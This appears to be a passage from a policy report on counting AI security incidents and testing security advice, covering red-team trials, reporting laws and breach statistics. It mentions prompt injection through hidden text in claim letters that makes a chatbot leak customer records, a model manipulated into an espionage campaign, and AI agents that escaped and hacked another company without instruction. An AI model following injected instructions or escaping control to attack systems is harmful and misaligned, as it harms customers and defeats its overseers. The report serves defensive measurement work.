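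A trial of this size would need about 12,800 free checks, so it suits automated scans better than visits from engineers. A trial could be much smaller if it measured something more common than incidents. For example, the NCSC could phone a random half of the organisations that receive an Early Warning alert, then see how many in each half still showed signs of a break-in a month later. If 25% of those called still showed signs, compared with 30% of the rest, about 1,250 organisations in each half would be enough to detect the difference. The result would show whether calls lead to repairs, but not whether they prevent losses.

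For AI systems, testing before and after the advice is probably the quickest option. A centre could recruit 80 firms with chatbots, have a red team attack all of them, and then help a random 40 to apply its advice. A few months later, the red team would attack all 80 again without knowing which had received help. If attacks succeeded against 60% of the chatbots in one group and 30% in the other, 40 firms per group would be about enough to detect the difference. The firms without help are essential because some chatbots would become safer anyway as suppliers update their models.

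The second round should include new attacks written for each chatbot after the changes. In the American government's hijacking tests, newly written attacks worked far more often than standard ones, so reusing the first round's attacks could make weak advice look effective. The broker's chatbot would suit such a trial. Using invented customers, the testers could hide instructions in claim letters and record how much money and how many customer records they obtained.

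A red-team trial tests whether an attack would succeed if somebody tried it. It can therefore provide the last term of the formula, the share of covered incidents that the advice blocks. It can't provide the baseline number of incidents, which requires counting the attacks that actually happen.

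## Whether AI security incidents can be counted

To count attacks on AI systems, a cyber centre needs a definition of an incident and victims who notice incidents and have a duty or some other reason to report them. To turn the count into a rate, it also needs a denominator, such as the number of AI systems in use.

Suppose hidden text in a claim letter makes an insurance broker's chatbot email out 300 customer records. The leak will enter a national count of AI security incidents only if the broker discovers it, decides to report it, and uses a form that distinguishes a hijacked chatbot from a stolen password. The count would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many chatbots were in use. If yearly incidents doubled from 100 to 200 while the number of company chatbots grew from 10,000 to 40,000, the yearly risk for each chatbot would halve, from 1% to 0.5%.

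Britain has a rough denominator for calculating an incident rate. In the government's latest Breaches Survey, 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, which would be about 290,000 firms. But that figure includes both firms whose staff draft letters with a public chatbot and firms whose AI agents approve refunds, where an attacker can do far more damage.

### One attack under several definitions

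An AI security incident can be defined as an event in which someone compromises an AI system, or an AI system compromises another system. This definition can be hard to apply to real cases. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's AI model into carrying out an espionage campaign. According to CNAS, the model did 80% to 90% of the work and people only supervised it.

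The campaign meets the second half of the definition because the model attacked other systems. Whether it meets the first half is debatable, because the attackers misled the model but did not steal or alter it. Official and public schemes would also count such a campaign differently, if each applied to it.

| Scheme | Likely treatment of the campaign |
|---|---|
| Public AI incident database | One incident, probably classed as misuse |
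| US guidance on control incidents | None, because attackers instructed the model |
| Planned US rule for critical infrastructure | One report from each victim the rule covers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | One report for each product flaw the attackers exploited |
| Japan's data breach rules | One report from each company that leaked personal data |

If the group had broken into five companies, the total could be zero, one, five or another number depending on the scheme, even if each scheme's rules were applied correctly.

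OpenAI's escaped agents, which hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, would get almost the opposite treatment. The American agencies would call the hack a control incident because nobody told the agents to do it. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Cyber Resilience Act's definition, under which a flaw counts as exploited only if solid evidence shows that a "malicious actor" has used it. It is doubtful whether an AI agent acting without instructions to attack is a malicious actor. A statistician who relied on either scheme alone could therefore miss one of the two best-known AI security incidents of the past two years.

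### What the existing sources miss

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on what journalists and users publish. Huwyler's classification used 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected in a little under six months, about five a week for the whole world. Many involved no attack on an AI system. These databases would probably miss a leak at a small insurance broker, and they might include a false report, such as the one Wang and colleagues found about the deleted Swedish television show.

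Vulnerability lists are much larger, with about 100,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-November, but they count flaws instead of attacks. A flaw appears once whether criminals used it against one company or 10,000. The lists also cover only flaws in products, so they would not include a mistake in the broker's own settings, such as giving its chatbot access to every customer's record. Sorting the entries has become harder too. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), NIST now adds context to only some of the flaws, which Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, attributes to cuts in staff and money.

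National centres hear directly from victims. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, but that total covers cyberattacks in general and does not separate out attacks on AI systems, such as the hijacking of a chatbot.

Insurers have a good reason to record losses carefully, but they see only the losses that customers claim for. The insurer At-Bay has a claims frequency of 0.12%, a rate at which 10,000 customers would make about 12 claims a year. Even if one in 20 of those claims involved an AI system, the insurer would see fewer than one such claim a year, too few to reveal a trend.

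AI developers can often describe an incident in the most detail because they have the model's logs. Anthropic, for example, caught the espionage campaign through its monitoring. But developers choose what to disclose and when, and in 2026 some revealed their agents' escapes only after outside researchers had found them. A developer that monitors closely and publishes everything will appear to have more incidents than a careless competitor. Developers also can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, as the broker's model does.

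### CISA's playbook for voluntary reports

In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. It is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA plans with companies, other federal agencies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what legal protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. CISA urged partners to build the process into their incident plans and to suggest improvements.

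It is unclear how much they have used it. CISA's announcement set no target for the number of reports and did not promise to publish a total. The agency has since lost specialists in AI security, and Daniel told Roll Call that it was sending fewer alerts. A company deciding whether to spend time on a voluntary report would presumably care whether anyone would analyse it and send back something useful.

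Even with enthusiastic partners, the playbook would not produce a reliable count of AI security incidents. Companies that join a government security partnership are unlikely to be typical, and a rise in reports might only mean that more companies had joined. The playbook is mainly useful for warning others quickly. If one partner reported a new way of hijacking a popular model, CISA could alert the rest without knowing how many attacks had occurred nationally.

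### Legal protection for sharing

A company that shares information about an attack may worry that a competitor, a regulator or a shareholder's lawyer will use it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove that worry. The act exempts shared information from freedom of information requests and bars regulators from using it against the company. It also gives some protection from antitrust law, and stronger protection from lawsuits if the company uses designated Homeland Security channels.

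These protections do not apply automatically. Many of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse's reports go through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, warns companies not to assume that reporting through a university-run platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The firm suggests considering a separate programme for protecting information about critical infrastructure, which has its own safeguards. Companies that voluntarily report incidents to CISA may also be able to use that programme.

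The act's authorisation was due to run out on 30 September 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Congress extended it in a stopgap funding bill, but only until 11 December. A longer renewal has bipartisan support. According to Roll Call, a House committee voted unanimously to extend the act to 2035, and Senator Gary Peters has sponsored two bills that would do the same. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech. Peters accuses him of confusing the act with the agency that shares its initials, CISA.

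Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups pressed Congress in early November to act before the deadline. Daniel, however, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing over the past year, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

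His observation makes the legislative staffer's guess of an 80% to 90% drop look high, but short extensions kept the act in force for most of that year, so it is not a fair test. Established members of a sharing group also have contracts and habits that would survive a lapse. AI companies that have never shared anything have neither, and they know the most about attacks on models. Daniel wants Congress to renew the act for a few years and use the time to add definitions for AI, including one for distillation.

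Renewing the act would make sharing safer but would not produce a count of AI security incidents. The act mainly protects companies that share signs of a threat, such as the address of a malicious server, and sharing is voluntary.

### Duties to report

Compulsory reporting should give a more complete count, at least among the organisations it covers. The main American and European rules are at different stages, and the UK has only begun to consider a reporting rule for AI.

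| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Many critical infrastructure organisations | Qualifying cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Final rule at the White House in November 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of digital products | Flaws under attack and severe incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force since 11 September 2026 |
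| AI Act (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems and developers of the most advanced models | Serious incidents | Normally 15 days for high-risk systems | Mostly postponed for high-risk systems |
| UK proposal | Undecided | Serious AI incidents and near misses | Undecided | Under consideration since October 2026 |

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in March 2022 but has no effect on companies until CISA issues the detailed rule. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a later target in May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US*). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

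Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. His estimate is based on the 2024 draft, which covers larger organisations in 16 sectors and some others, such as hospitals, whatever their size. The final scope could be narrower. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October note from the law firm Wiley, said the new text was not public and it was unclear how much CISA had changed the draft. Either version would probably leave out a firm as small as the broker.

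CIRCIA also tries to ease companies' fear of talking to an authority. The government could not use a report as evidence in an enforcement action, though Balonis notes that this protection would not cover the facts behind the report or answers to a subpoena. A company that failed to report could receive a subpoena, so reporting would usually be safer.

More reporting duties can also produce more duplicate reports. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that an American utility may already have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Adding up the agencies' totals would count that incident several times. CIRCIA provides for a council to reconcile the requirements, which could help statisticians as well as utilities.

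CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November. According to Mascellino, it covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and describes attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework. CISA could usefully add a question about whether the attacker targeted the victim's own AI system or got in through it. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, but the broker would know from its logs that the chatbot had sent the emails.

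The EU has done more to avoid duplicates. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Act, a manufacturer reports only once, through a single platform. The report goes to a national response team, which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is available. The EU's cybersecurity agency normally gets a copy immediately. Markovic (2026) adds in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that a company with several affected product lines must still send exactly one notification per event.

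This should make the EU's total fairly clean, but it will count exploited flaws and severe product incidents, not victims. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines severe incidents by their effect on a product's security, for example on the confidentiality of its data. Brombach notes that events confined to a company's development environment matter only if they could compromise products in use. An agent's escape from a developer's test might therefore never appear in the total.

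Prompt injection is also hard to count under the scheme. A company that sells chatbots would have to decide whether its product's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is a vulnerability under the act. If it is, the company might have to report a flaw that it can reduce but never remove. If it isn't, the total will leave out one of the main ways of attacking a chatbot. Two companies could reasonably decide differently, and their numbers would not be comparable.

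The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by the resulting harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The cause can be an attack or an ordinary malfunction, so even a complete set of reports would mix security incidents with safety incidents. The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will probably produce few reports soon, because the EU has moved the main deadline for many of these systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, but there are few such developers.

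### Near misses

The UK government announced in October 2026 that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The Cabinet Office left the details for discussion with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out any new measures. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, because these could spread faster than the emergencies it normally plans for. The EU's new platform is due to accept voluntary reports of near misses in a later phase.

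Near misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. A developer learns almost as much when an agent finds a live database password during a test but does not use it as when an agent deletes the database. Near misses should also be more common than disasters, so investigators have more to study.

Near-miss reports are much less suitable for a national count. Suppose a broker's filter blocks 400 malicious letters in a year. The broker could report 400 near misses, one continuing attack, or nothing at all because the filter worked as intended. A competitor with no filter would have nothing to report until it lost money. The better-protected firm would look more dangerous, and a regulator that ranked firms by their near misses would give them a reason to stop looking for them. These reports are best judged by how many useful repairs they lead to.

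### How a rising count can accompany better security

Suppose 100 AI security incidents happen in a country in one year and victims detect 40% of them. The next year, better defences reduce the number of incidents to 70, and better monitoring raises the detection rate to 70%. If victims report everything they detect, the official count rises from 40 to 49, even though the number of incidents has fallen by 30%.

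When firms follow a cyber centre's advice to log what their chatbots do, they will find incidents they used to miss, so good advice can look harmful for the first year or two. New reporting duties also raise the count. When CIRCIA's reporting requirements take effect, the number of reports to CISA will almost certainly rise even if attackers do nothing new.

The number of attempts matters as well. The recorded count is roughly:

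recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims detect × share of those that they report

In the example, the 100 incidents in the first year might have come from 1,000 attempts, of which 10% succeeded. In the second year, only 7% did. If cheap AI agents had also increased the attempts to 5,000, there would have been 350 incidents, 245 of them recorded. The recorded count would be about six times as high as in the first year, even though each attempt was less likely to succeed.

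A centre can estimate some of these shares. To measure detection, it could recruit volunteer firms and have testers secretly stage 50 harmless break-ins. If the firms noticed 35, their detection rate would be 70%, and dividing the 49 recorded incidents by 0.7 would give the true total of 70. Volunteers are probably more alert than other firms, so this method would tend to underestimate the total.

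Another method estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two sets of reports. If two bodies each hear about 60 incidents and 36 appear on both lists, the second body has heard about 60% of the first body's incidents. Its own 60 are therefore probably about 60% of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. This works only if incidents known to one body are no more likely than others to reach the second. In practice, large and obvious incidents tend to reach both. If there were really 100 incidents and this raised the overlap to 45, the estimate would fall to 80. The bodies would also have to match their records, which is hard when they define an incident differently.

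### Japan's breach reports in October 2026

Attackers can quickly change a count of incidents, as Japan's figures show. Companies there must report breaches of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives the monthly numbers of reports involving unauthorised access in a statistical note, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

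| Month in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times that of September. Companies are unlikely to have become five times better at noticing breaches within a few weeks, so more successful attacks probably explain much of the increase. *Double Trouble (2026)*, a Nippon.com article, reports that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI tools, which are good at finding weaknesses. But the regulator's figures do not record whether attackers used AI, so they can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

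The number of separate attacks may have risen less than the number of reports. A single attack on a cloud provider can affect many of its customers, and Nippon.com says such cases are becoming more common. The regulator also warns that a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report the same event. A break-in at one provider that affected 200 customers could therefore add 201 reports to the total, one from each customer and one from the provider.

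Other features of the data make the total too low. It leaves out government bodies, and companies in industries such as finance and telecoms that report through other authorities. The figures are also preliminary, and the number of people affected was still unknown in 197 of the 830 October cases.

A Japanese agency that had published excellent security advice on 1 October would still have seen reports rise sharply over the next two weeks. It could not have concluded that the advice had failed, because the companies that followed it might have suffered even more breaches without it. The agency also could not have learned anything about attacks on AI systems from the figures, because the total does not separate breaches through hijacked chatbots from breaches through old email servers.
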